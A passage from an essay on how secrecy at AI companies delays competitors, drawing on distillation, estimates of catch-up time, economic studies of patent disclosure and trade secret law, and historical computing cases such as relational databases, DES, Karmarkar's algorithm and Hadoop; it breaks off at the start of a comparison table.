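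Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result, on how to balance model size against training data, before DeepMind published it. At least three companies already had the method, so it gave none of them much advantage over the others. Universities and smaller developers had to wait for the paper.

By contrast, OpenAI had reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, the method behind o1, well before its competitors did. It kept the method secret, though Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it. If that is true, a company can badly underestimate how long its secret will last, and so think it has little to lose by publishing.

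Laboratories probably arrive at the same theorems independently more often than they arrive at the same training methods, because researchers generally know which theorems are worth proving. To find a better training method, a researcher has to think of trying it and then run expensive experiments to show that it works.

### Learning from the product

Rivals who use a product can work out part of the model's design from its test results, its answers and how fast it replies. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues extracted one complete layer of two small OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen queries, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their programming interfaces in response. This kind of attack reveals details of a model's design but not how it was trained.

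Distillation trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. The new model picks up much of what the stronger one can do, but its developer learns little about how those capabilities were achieved. A firm that is behind can therefore close most of the gap through distillation and still be unable to advance further on its own.

Distillation is quick, since the follower needs only enough time to gather a model's answers and train on them, but it cannot start until the leader releases something. A participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves, partly to prevent this copying, and to sell smaller ones distilled from them. Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, also makes copying harder. Contract terms help less, since the seller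 has to find out who is breaking them.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

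Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official said that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

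All of these people have an interest in how much distillation contributed. If it explains most of China's progress, American controls look wise and Chinese engineering looks less impressive. The defence that distillation is a standard technique addresses whether it is proper, not how much it contributed. DeepSeek's small models gained far more from distillation than from reinforcement learning, so the effect can be large, but they were distilled from DeepSeek's own R1 rather than an American model. The best test would be to cut the Chinese companies off from American models and see whether they fell further behind, but nobody has managed to do that cleanly.

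Distillation also makes it harder to judge how well firms keep their methods secret. Buck points out that if open-weight models get much of their performance from distillation, they will look closer to the leading models than their makers' own methods would justify. Their makers may therefore know much less than the models' test scores suggest.

### Guesses at the total delay

No one has directly observed how long secrecy delays other AI companies, so the available figures are informed guesses. The most detailed one concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. In 2022, the researcher Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread afterward.

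Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor an earlier one on how performance improves with scale, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Nobody announced a comparable model until a year after GPT-3, and a DeepMind researcher told him that GPT-3 had given the company "an organizational push" to build a larger one. Cottier ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do first among the factors that sped up other developers. Publicity therefore seems to have mattered even though the method was also public.

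Cottier also estimated how much time other developers would have saved if OpenAI had released its training code. EleutherAI, a group made up largely of part-time volunteers, would have finished its own model about two months sooner. Meta would have saved about two weeks, because large companies already had their own code and engineers. The main constraint for most developers was computing power, which he put at 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries for a project of this kind.

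These figures cover a period when OpenAI still published its design in detail and a few million dollars of computing was enough to catch up. They are one person's careful judgements, and their ranges run from a negligible delay to one that would matter a great deal.

Buck's more recent guess, from May 2026, is that inside information at a leading AI company is equivalent to seeing about 2.5 months ahead. He would be indifferent between a job at such a company, with access to everything an employee would normally learn, and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months later, including rumours. AI company staff he asked gave a similar figure on average, but he did not survey them systematically and says he is not very sure of it.

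This does not measure how long secrecy delays a competitor. Buck is asking what would help him make AI safer, so he puts most weight on how companies train their models to behave well and least on algorithms and model designs, which a rival would most want. He is also unusually well connected, so a university researcher without his friends would gain more from the job. The crystal ball only gives him information, but a competitor also has to build what it learns about, which took 70% as long as the original work in Mansfield's study.

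Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. Three doubted that companies could keep an advantage for long, citing job moves, espionage and parallel discovery. Twelve expected companies to keep their most useful models private to stay ahead, which makes sense only if secrecy gives them some benefit. The interviewers counted only the arguments that people happened to raise, so these figures don't show how many researchers held each view. The two views are also compatible, since a company may value a lead that lasts only a few months.

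Buck expects inside information to become less valuable for a while, as competition pushes companies to release models sooner. He thinks this could reverse if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled clearly ahead. It would then have less need to sell its best models, so other firms would have nothing to distil. Its staff might also stop gossiping, and it would make far more progress in two months than companies do now.

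## What studies outside AI show about disclosure and diffusion

Cottier and Buck had to guess how much delay secrecy causes, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed if the secrets had been published. Economists who study older industries face a similar problem. If inventions that become public early attract more follow-up work, the cause may be the early disclosure, or it may be that firms disclose their best inventions first. A few studies avoid this problem by looking at times when a law, an antitrust case or a wartime government changed what inventors had to reveal or share. Most measure follow-up work by counting citations in later patents.

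### Making inventors publish sooner

Before late 2000, an American inventor could keep a patent application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The European Patent Office had always published applications 18 months after filing. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 introduced the same rule for American applications filed from 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the change in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions. Applicants could opt out if they agreed not to seek patents abroad, and 8.6% of successful applicants did.

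In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu estimate that the Act brought publication forward by about a year and a half. In a 2022 working paper, Hegde and colleagues measured the Act's effects by comparing citations to 316,563 American patents with citations to their European "twins", patents on the same inventions. Europe's publication rule did not change, so if the inventions had become more popular for some other reason, citations to the European twins should have risen too.

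Relative to their twins, American patents received 5.7% more citations in the five years after publication and 14.7% more in ten years, but fewer in the first three years. Hegde and colleagues count citations from the date an application becomes public. Under the old rule, that was the grant date, when patents tend to attract a burst of attention. The time from an American patent's filing to its citation by other inventors fell by 25% to 29%.

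The researchers also tested whether inventors were repeating one another's work. They compared each patent with those that other organisations filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later, when the new rule would have let the later inventors read the earlier application. The typical later patent became about 12% more similar to the earlier one, but the most similar patents became about 2% less similar. This suggests that inventors built on each other's ideas more often and duplicated them less. However, an alternative measure based on the patents' text did not show the drop among the most similar ones.

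The laureates' fear that inventors would do less does not seem to have come true. Companies in fields with long waits for patents had the most secrecy to lose. Those whose applications became public about 16 months sooner increased their R&D spending by about 4%, which Hegde and colleagues compare to raising the R&D tax credit from 20% to 26%. This result covers only publicly traded companies.

The study's main weakness is that the European twins were already public, so an American engineer who read European applications would have learned nothing new from the Act. The comparison works only if American inventors paid less attention to foreign applications, and there is some evidence that they did. When the researchers used Japanese twins, which were published in Japanese, the time to a first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins in the same analysis. Inventions filed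 through an international system that publishes everything in one place gained very little. If this reasoning is right, the study understates the effect of making a completely secret method public.

The extra citations may also overstate how much inventors learned. After the Act, patents drew on a narrower range of earlier work and their owners were less likely to pay to renew them, so some of the additional follow-up work was probably minor. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) avoids this problem by looking at licences, which companies have to pay for. In biomedicine, the Act shortened the wait for a licensing deal by about ten months on average, and deals became more likely shortly after the 18-month publication date.

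### Forbidding inventors to publish

During the Second World War, the American government ordered some patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. A law of July 1940 let the patent office issue these orders if disclosure might endanger public safety or defence. The office stopped examining the applications, and anyone who broke an order risked prison. By the end of the war it had issued about 11,200 orders, covering about one in 25 of the patent applications filed. Many of the inventions involved radar, cryptography or synthetic rubber.

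Simply comparing secret patents with others would be misleading, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited inventions with secrecy orders more than one and a half times as often as typical inventions of the same kind and year. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, therefore used the fact that the government cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. An inventor who had applied in 1940 could have waited years by then, compared with only months for one who had applied in 1945.

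| Year of application | Extra wait for a patent because of a secrecy order |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years |
| 1941 | 2.3 years |
| 1942 | 1.3 years |
| 1943 | 0.8 years |
| 1944 | 0.4 years (not statistically significant) |
| 1945 | 0.2 years (not statistically significant) |

Gross compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the gap between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He also compared the secret patents with about 13,000 that officials had considered keeping secret but did not.

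Among inventions from firms and individuals without contracts under the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. There was no such pattern among patents that officials had considered making secret but did not. The gap came mainly from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and it then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was lost, but inventors did not permanently forget the secret ideas.

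He found no effect on inventions by the government's contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers and others they could vouch for, so their work may have reached the people best placed to use it. Secrecy seems to harm follow-up work less when inventors can share within a trusted group than when they can't share at all, though contractors, unlike other inventors, also had a government customer.

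The secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions secret. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents through other patents and Google Books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents, but then their use jumped. He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in them, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

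Secrecy also reduced firms' later patenting. Among firms without wartime research contracts, those with all their patents in a field sealed were about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than those with almost none sealed. They may have cut their research in the field, or they may have decided it was safer not to apply for patents there. Gross thinks they more likely cut their research, because small firms reacted most, and he would expect large firms to be the most likely to switch to informal secrecy.

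Besides stopping publication, the orders delayed inventors' patents and could keep products that might have inspired imitators off the market by preventing sales. Gross cannot separate these effects from the effect of stopping publication. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so he cannot see follow-up work in patents granted before then, although his study of words covers part of that gap. The study also does not show that the orders slowed American invention overall, and the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war.

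### Knowing a method and being allowed to use it

In 1956 the American government settled an antitrust case against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that owned the research laboratory Bell Labs. Under the settlement, Bell had to license its existing patents to almost anyone for free and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. The free licensing covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of unexpired US patents.

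Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched 4,533 of Bell's patents with 70,180 patents from other organisations that had the same year, technical class and number of citations by 1949, when the government sued Bell. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often. In mid-1954 Bell offered to settle the case by licensing all its patents for reasonable royalties, though only the final settlement made them free. Citations to Bell's patents rose above those to the matched patents in 1955 and fell back in 1960, around when the average patent in the sample expired. Given this timing, the settlement fairly likely caused the difference.

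Other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more in the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies. Bell's royalties had been between 1% and 6% of sales, so small firms may have benefited as much from not having to negotiate with Bell as from not having to pay royalties.

There was no increase in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over, which accounted for 42% of Bell's patents. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could use Bell's technology for free but had nobody to sell to. This is an extreme example of how complementary assets let a firm keep its profit even when rivals know its methods.

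This study is often relevant to arguments about openness, but it provides little evidence about secrecy, because Bell's patents were already public and the settlement changed who could use them. If anything, it shows that publication alone had left much follow-up work undone. Bell also had less to lose from sharing than a company competing in the industries where newcomers used its patents, because regulators set its returns and the settlement kept it out of those industries. Other companies' follow-up work increased by more than Bell's own declined.

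### When the law makes secrecy safer

Governments can also influence disclosure by changing how well the law protects secrets. Starting in 1981, American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times. The Act made it riskier to obtain a competitor's secrets improperly, but people could still discover a secret independently or take apart a product to see how it worked.

Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, observes that most products combine several techniques, each of which a firm can patent or keep secret. Better protection for secrets makes secrecy more attractive, so the firm patents fewer techniques in each product. But it also makes new products more profitable, and a firm that launches more products may end up with more patents. Economists therefore cannot tell from theory which effect will be larger.

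Png measured how strongly the law protected each company's research, based on the states where the company did that research, and compared companies' patenting as the states changed their laws. Trends in local industry might have led states to adopt the Act, which would distort the comparison. He therefore predicted each state's adoption of the Act from its adoption of three other uniform laws, since some states tend to adopt uniform laws in general.

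Companies exposed to the Act obtained 38.6% fewer patents after one year, and the effect shrank in later years. This fits the theory if firms can start hiding techniques faster than they can launch new products. The effect was larger among companies with high profit margins and large research budgets. It was also larger where courts were less willing to enforce non-compete agreements, which suggests that firms used trade secret law as a substitute for those agreements.

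The estimate is surprisingly large, since courts already protected trade secrets before the Act. It also depends on the other uniform laws having no effect of their own on patenting. More importantly, the study measures what firms patented, not what their rivals learned. If firms hid techniques that their rivals would soon have discovered anyway, the secrecy did little to slow diffusion.

Png's companion paper, *Law and Innovation* (2017), found that the Act was associated with 3.1% more R&D in computers and office equipment and 3.2% more in pharmaceuticals, but no significant change in soaps or industrial machinery. In computers, then, the same law seems to have encouraged research and discouraged disclosure, which is the trade-off Arrow described.

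Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that stronger trade secret protection reduced patents on processes more than patents on products. That makes sense, because customers can inspect a product but usually cannot see how it was made. In a simulation, they also found that the loss of disclosure could greatly affect follow-up invention. That result depends on their assumptions about how inventors learn, while the finding about patents comes from data.

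Some states went further and let employers stop an inventor from taking a new job if the inventor would "inevitably disclose" secrets there. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors in these states with inventors elsewhere and found that the rule reduced innovation, measured by individuals' patents. They found no support for the explanation that patents fell because inventors changed jobs less and so combined fewer ideas. The fall may partly mean that employers kept more inventions secret, so the result does not directly contradict Png's finding about R&D.

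Stronger trade secret law might increase spillovers rather than reduce them, according to a theory by Andrea Fosfuri and Thomas Rønde that Wang (2023) describes. In this theory, firms that can protect their secrets do not have to pay employees as much, so locating near competitors costs them less. The firms then cluster together and learn more from each other.

### Has diffusion slowed across the economy?

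The studies above each examine one change in the rules. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates make a broader claim, that knowledge now passes more slowly from America's leading firms to the rest. They want to explain why a few firms have come to dominate many markets and why new firms have become less common.

Akcigit and Ates (2020) model each industry as a race between competing firms. Followers can learn from the leader, which keeps the race close and gives the leader a reason to keep innovating. If followers learn more slowly, the gap widens and some of them stop trying. Akcigit and Ates argue that the leader then faces less pressure and has less reason to experiment. Slower diffusion can therefore reduce research by both the leader and its followers. Arrow, by contrast, worried that fast diffusion would leave inventors with too little profit.

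*What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2023) fits a model to American data to compare possible causes of the trends in business dynamism. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the model includes four: corporate taxes, government support for research, the cost of entering a market, and knowledge diffusion. A decline in diffusion explained the trends best. The Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) restates the conclusion that slower diffusion can account for most of the trends.

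However, Akcigit and Ates did not measure diffusion directly. In their model, diffusion is the rate at which followers catch up with leaders, and they inferred that this rate had fallen because a fall would produce the patterns they saw. Anything that makes it harder to catch up would look the same, including a shortage of customers, data or money. Slower diffusion may be the best of the four explanations and still be wrong. In an earlier paper, they say only that it "could be" a significant driver and that economists need to investigate further.

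The working-paper version of *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* offers some direct evidence about diffusion. It reports that the firms with the most patents own a growing share of new ones, and it suggests that market leaders, especially since 2000, have used patents to limit the diffusion of knowledge. But patents make a method public while restricting who may use it, as Bell's did before 1956. After 2000, the American patent office also began publishing applications sooner, so late publication of patents cannot explain a slowdown in that period. If knowledge is spreading more slowly, legal barriers, missing assets or unpatented secrets must be responsible. The decline in corporate papers that Arora and colleagues documented could also have contributed.

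In *The New Goliaths* (2022), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argues that big firms in many industries have built large software systems that their smaller competitors cannot buy or copy. In an article adapted from the book, *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (Bessen 2022), he says that businesses used to face a steady risk that a newcomer with a new technology would overtake them, but that these systems have made it much harder for newcomers to displace market leaders.

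American firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on custom software and software they wrote for themselves, nearly as much as they invested in industrial equipment other than computers, according to *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen 2021). Only about 4% of software developers worked in Big Tech industries, so software development extends beyond companies like Google and Amazon. Bessen (2023) cites a study finding that promising technology start-ups became less likely after 2000 to grow big enough for a valuable sale or stock market listing.

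Bessen thinks the law makes this worse. He told an interviewer for the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that non-compete agreements and stronger trade secret law stop employees from taking what they have learned to other firms. Much of what they have learned was never in a patent. He hopes that firms will "unbundle" their systems by selling others access to parts of them, and that this will speed up diffusion.

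Critics doubt that private software is the main cause of slow diffusion. A writer for IPWatchdog (2022), a website about patents, suggests that the causes are uncertainty about whether patents are valid and big firms' reluctance to license their software or pay for other people's. These problems would also slow diffusion, but the remedy would be stronger patents instead of more sharing. Many IPWatchdog readers earn their living from patents, so they have reason to find this explanation appealing.

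A reviewer for the New York Journal of Books objects more broadly that Bessen uses a single cause to explain slow growth, declining entrepreneurship, inequality and the dominance of big firms. Each has several other plausible causes. Well-run firms may also grow quickly and invest heavily in software, in which case some of the growth attributed to software would come from their other strengths.

Secrecy is also only part of Bessen's argument. A small retailer may understand how a large one uses software to manage its stock but have too few shops to justify building the same system. Publishing the code would help somewhat, but the retailer would still need data and engineers. In Bessen's account, access to working systems matters at least as much as knowing how to build them.

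### What carries over to AI

Patents and AI methods differ in ways that affect how far we can rely on this evidence. A patent application must describe an invention clearly enough for a skilled person to make it. But much of what AI researchers know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and have not written it down, or could not easily do so. For example, they may have a feel for which warning signs in a training run matter. A rule that forced companies to publish would therefore probably transfer less knowledge than patents do. Hiring the researchers would transfer more, so studies of trade secret law and job moves may be closer to AI than patent studies are.

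However, some AI methods, such as the transformer, are easy to write down, and code runs much the same on anyone's computers if they have enough of them. Codified and tacit knowledge also complement each other, since a published method is most useful to a laboratory whose staff already have the practical skill to use it.

An American patent now lasts up to 20 years from application, but a particular way of training an AI model may be out of date within a year. A rule that made AI companies publish after 18 months would therefore reveal many methods that their rivals had already discovered or no longer needed.

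A delay that looks trivial by the standards of patents could still matter for an AI method with a short useful life. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a patented chemical process is useful for 15 years and secrecy keeps others from using it for the first 18 months. They miss a tenth of its useful life. If an AI training method is useful for one year and secrecy keeps others from using it for three months, they miss a quarter.

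The effect of secrecy also depends on why a method goes out of date. If a better method builds on the old one, a laboratory that never learned the old one may struggle to understand or invent its successor, which is how Gross explains his missing generation of inventions. The laboratory loses very little if an unrelated method replaces the old one. Some AI methods also last. The transformer is more than nine years old, and developers still build on it, so the studies of patents may be a better guide to the few most important AI methods than to the many small improvements.

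The 18-month rule gives a rough idea of how much of a period of secrecy turns into delay in follow-up work. It made applications public about 18 months sooner. The average wait for a patent's first citation fell by only three or four months in the raw figures, from 30–33 months to 27–29, while the comparison with European twins implies a fall of roughly eight to ten months. So inventors followed up sooner by between a fifth and a half of the 18 months. Some of the knowledge had presumably already spread by other routes, including European publication.

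If the same proportion held in AI, DeepMind's reported six-month embargo would delay others by one to three months. This estimate is very weak, because AI researchers gossip more and change jobs more often than most inventors, and six months is a much larger part of an AI method's life. Still, each month of secrecy probably delays other laboratories by less than a month, since that has been true even of patents.

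The finding that publication increased R&D is the least likely to carry over to AI. Under the American rule, inventors who published could still get a patent, and they could later claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention in the meantime. An AI company that published a training method would usually have no such protection. The rule also required everyone who sought patents abroad to publish, so each applicant could read its rivals' applications. A company that publishes by choice doesn't get access to its rivals' work in return.

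The evidence from the Bell settlement may be most relevant to small AI developers. Small, new companies gained the most from free access to Bell's patents. Cottier estimated that volunteers would also have gained more than Meta from OpenAI's code for GPT-3. But small companies gained only in markets where Bell did not control the customers. Developers who get a free method today may likewise have to reach users through products that their largest competitors own.

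The most basic difference is that patents are recorded. Gross could study secret inventions because the government kept a list of them and opened the files after the war. Nobody keeps a similar list of the methods that AI companies decide not to publish. To repeat his study for AI, researchers would need companies' internal records of what they discovered, when they discovered it, and when they disclosed it. They would then have to compare those dates with the dates when rivals made the same discoveries.

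## Four cases from the history of computing

Participants in a few famous computing cases later recorded what happened and when. IBM published its work on databases but did not disclose a way of breaking ciphers. AT&T published the idea behind a new algorithm and withheld the details that made it fast. Google described two of its systems thoroughly but did not release the code.

### IBM and the relational database

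In June 1970 Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, published "A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks" in a leading computing journal. He proposed organizing data in tables, so that people could ask for information without knowing how the computer had stored it.

IBM was in no hurry to sell a database of this kind because it did not want to undermine IMS, an older database that already earned it a lot of money. In 1974 it began a research prototype, System R, to test Codd's ideas. The same year its researchers began publishing papers on the language now called SQL, as O'Reilly's *Brief History of SQL in Relational Database Systems* recounts.

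Outsiders followed this work closely. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, was building a relational database called Ingres, and one of the researchers recalls in The Register's *Codd almighty! How IBM cracked System R* (2013) that the Ingres and IBM teams probably met every six months. Ed Oates, a mathematician, read about System R in an IBM journal and discussed it with Larry Ellison, a programmer who had once worked for IBM. Their company, now called Oracle, sold the first commercial SQL database in 1979, according to Oracle's *History of SQL*. The Berkeley researchers started a company in 1980. IBM did not announce its first SQL product until 1981.

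Ellison wanted Oracle's database to behave exactly like System R, but IBM would not reveal System R's error codes. The refusal seems to have done Oracle little harm. When the Computer History Museum (2013) brought together people from the early industry, it chose the five relational databases it considered most significant, and four came from companies other than IBM.

Secrecy cannot explain why nine years passed between Codd's paper and Oracle's product. The delay was partly because nobody knew at first whether a relational database could be fast enough for everyday business. Oracle FAQ's *System R* credits IBM's prototype with showing that it could, which took IBM's researchers much of the 1970s. Arrow's argument about monopolists helps explain why a newcomer then moved first, since IBM risked losing sales of IMS and Oracle had no existing sales to lose.

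### IBM and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM developed a cipher that the American government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The full algorithm was public, but IBM did not publish the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave them in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

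DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of a secret key, then looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes. Someone without the key can't trace a single message far through the rounds, because the key affects every lookup.

Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following two messages at once. DES combines a message with the key by flipping the message's bits wherever the key has a 1. It flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them doesn't change, and the attacker knows it without knowing the key. An S-box then turns some differences into others more often than chance would suggest. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs to the first S-box produce the same output difference. The attacker strings together likely changes across the rounds, has a huge number of message pairs encrypted,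 and looks for a pair whose encrypted versions differ in the predicted way, because that pair reveals something about the key.

IBM's designers ensured that no output difference could come from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that the difference passes through cuts the attacker's chances to a quarter or less. They also designed the cipher so that the difference would pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The attack on DES therefore needs about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, all encrypted by the target's own machine, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

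He gives these dates:

- **By 1974:** IBM's team knows the technique, which it calls the "T attack".
- **1988:** Bert den Boer uses some of the same ideas to break a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, in Israel, begin their own investigation.
- **1989:** Shamir demonstrates an attack on a shortened DES at a conference without explaining how it works.
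- **1990:** Sean Murphy publishes the method, which he has used on a newer version of FEAL. Several papers by Biham and Shamir soon follow.

IBM therefore had the method 14 to 16 years before academics did. Coppersmith says IBM kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's codebreaking agency. The method worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

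This is a participant's account, written two decades later, but part of it has independent support. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir found that their attack was faster than trying every key only on versions of DES with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher. They concluded that the unpublished design rules had been crucial. IBM also had a commercial reason to speak up, because many people suspected it of hiding a deliberate weakness in DES. The case is therefore weak evidence about the profit motive, though it does better at showing how long a secret can last.

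DES protected its users against differential cryptanalysis even though they had never heard of it. Designers of other ciphers were worse off. NTT, for example, could hardly defend FEAL against a method it did not know existed.

### AT&T and Karmarkar's algorithm

Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way for an airline to fuel its planes. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The standard technique, the simplex method, dates from 1947 and moves along the edges from corner to corner. It usually works well, but mathematicians had constructed problems on which it was impractically slow.

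In April 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, a mathematician at AT&T's Bell Labs, presented a method that cuts through the interior instead. At each step it reshapes the solid to put the current plan at the centre, moves in the direction that improves the plan fastest, and undoes the reshaping. Karmarkar proved that the method, unlike simplex, could never become hopelessly slow. He also claimed it was about 50 times faster than simplex on the largest problems he had tried.

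Mathematicians were soon passing around copies of his paper, and American Airlines and Exxon were studying the method, as Gleick (1984) reported in the New York Times that November. Ronald Graham, who directed mathematical research at Bell Labs, told Gleick, "A creation of pure thought cannot be protected."

Karmarkar's linear programming paper appeared in a journal in December 1984 with the method and the proof but no computational details. According to Schrijver's *The New Linear Programming Method of Karmarkar*, Karmarkar explained some of his practical tricks at a conference the following August but refused to disclose his test problems, programs and running times in full. One pioneer of the field told a newspaper that he habitually mistrusted "all secret mathematics". Schrijver acknowledged that Bell Labs might have had respectable reasons for withholding the details, such as a program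 that was not yet ready to sell.

By then AT&T had found a way to protect a creation of pure thought. It applied for a patent on 19 April 1985, five months after Graham's remark, and received it on 10 May 1988, according to the European Patent Office's *Method and apparatus for efficient resource allocation* (1990). The American patent, Karmarkar's *Methods and apparatus for efficient resource allocation*, presented the algorithm as part of a system for tasks such as routing telephone calls. AT&T's incentives changed at about this time. The 1956 settlement that had kept it out of other businesses ended when the company broke up in January 1984, which left it free to sell computers and software.

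Outsiders wrote their own versions of the algorithm before AT&T released its details. *Karmarkar's Linear Programming Algorithm* (1986) explained the method fully enough for readers to program it. Saltzman (1994), in *Square root algorithm patent*, says that these independent versions needed as few steps as Karmarkar had predicted, but that each step was slow. Each step requires solving a very large set of equations in which most of the numbers are zero, and a program runs much faster if it arranges the equations so that those numbers stay zero. Two 1989 papers by Karmarkar and his collaborators revealed that this was the key to making the method fast. Engineers had published the necessary techniques by 1981.

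The main idea was also older than Karmarkar's paper. At the same 1985 conference, Margaret Wright presented a proof that his algorithm was a special case of the barrier method, which adds a penalty that grows as a plan approaches the edge of the solid. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick had described this method in a prize-winning book in 1968. According to Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, they had noted that it applied to linear programming but did not expect it to compete with simplex. Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, recalls that using such methods for linear programming had been "unthinkable" because simplex was so dominant. Karmarkar's announcement changed that, and a great deal of research followed.

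AT&T turned the algorithm into KORBX, a package of software and an eight-processor computer priced at $8.9 million. AT&T published timings in 1989, five years after the first claims. In *The AT&T KORBX System*, Cheng, Houck and colleagues compared KORBX with MINOS, a widely used simplex program. With both programs on one processor, KORBX was faster on 30 of the 31 problems that both solved. The median speed-up, calculated from their figures, was about 3.4 times. KORBX was more than 50 times faster on only two problems, both of which AT&T had added to a standard public collection. The claim of a fiftyfold gain was therefore misleading for most problems, though true of some large ones.

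In the autumn of 1989 David Shanno and two colleagues presented a comparison in which their program, OB1, outperformed AT&T's KORBX. AT&T then wrote that they could not sell OB1 because AT&T's patent covered all such methods. They thought this was absurd but could not afford to fight it, so they accepted a licence, which proved unworkable. They closed their company and helped the software firm CPLEX write a similar program, which they were careful to call a "barrier" code. Shanno says that, as far as he knows, AT&T never tried to enforce the patent again.

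Shanno was a competitor of AT&T, and Saltzman had written a paper with him, so neither is neutral. But AT&T's own paper supports Shanno's point that KORBX did not use the exact version of the algorithm in Karmarkar's patent. Saltzman says AT&T sold only two systems at full price.

Some people Saltzman quotes believed that Bell Labs would have kept the algorithm secret if it could not have patented it. This is doubtful for the main idea, because Karmarkar presented it a year before AT&T applied for the patent, and Graham was still saying months later that nobody could protect it. The patent mostly made it harder for rivals to sell a method they already understood.

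### Google's papers and Hadoop

In the early 2000s Google stored and processed copies of much of the web on thousands of ordinary computers, some of which were always breaking down. In October 2003 it published a paper on the file system that spread the data over these machines, and in December 2004 it published one on MapReduce, its system for processing the data.

A programmer who uses MapReduce writes two short functions. In a program that counts how often each word appears on the web, the first function lists every word on each page, and the second adds up the entries for each word. MapReduce divides the work among many computers and repeats any work that a broken machine fails to finish.

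Google wrote its first version of MapReduce in February 2003, 22 months before the paper. The paper was detailed and included lessons that another team might have taken a while to learn. For example, a few slow computers can hold up an entire job, so MapReduce also gives the last unfinished tasks to other machines. Sorting a trillion bytes of data took 891 seconds with this trick and 1,283 seconds without it. But Google did not release the code, which in any case relied on an in-house system for managing its computers.

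Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella were then building Nutch, a free search engine, and could not see how to run it on thousands of machines. They spent most of 2004 writing their own version of Google's file system, using the paper as a specification, according to BigDATAwire (2015). They had a working MapReduce by early 2005, a few months after Google's second paper (*A Brief History of Apache Hadoop*). In February 2006 the file system and MapReduce became a separate project, Hadoop.

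Making the working program reliable was harder. Cutting said in BigDATAwire's *Happy Birthday, Hadoop* (2016) that he had worried the project would "fizzle and be forgotten" without substantial help. He joined Yahoo, one of Google's main competitors in search, and Yahoo assigned a large team to the project. In Noyes's *How a little open source project came to dominate big data* (2014), Cutting says that tens of Yahoo engineers needed several more years to make Hadoop stable. Yahoo announced in February 2008 that it was using Hadoop to build its search index. By 2014 more than half of the 50 largest American companies used it, according to firms that sold Hadoop services.

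Google's code might have saved these engineers some time, though they would have had to separate it from Google's other systems first. Publishing the method alone helped a direct competitor, as it did again with the transformer. Helping Yahoo apparently did Google little harm, because Yahoo also needed good search results, users and advertisers to catch up.

### Comparing the delays

| Method | Firm had it | Method became public | Outsiders' version | Total wait | Most that secrecy could explain |
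|---|---|---|---|---|---|
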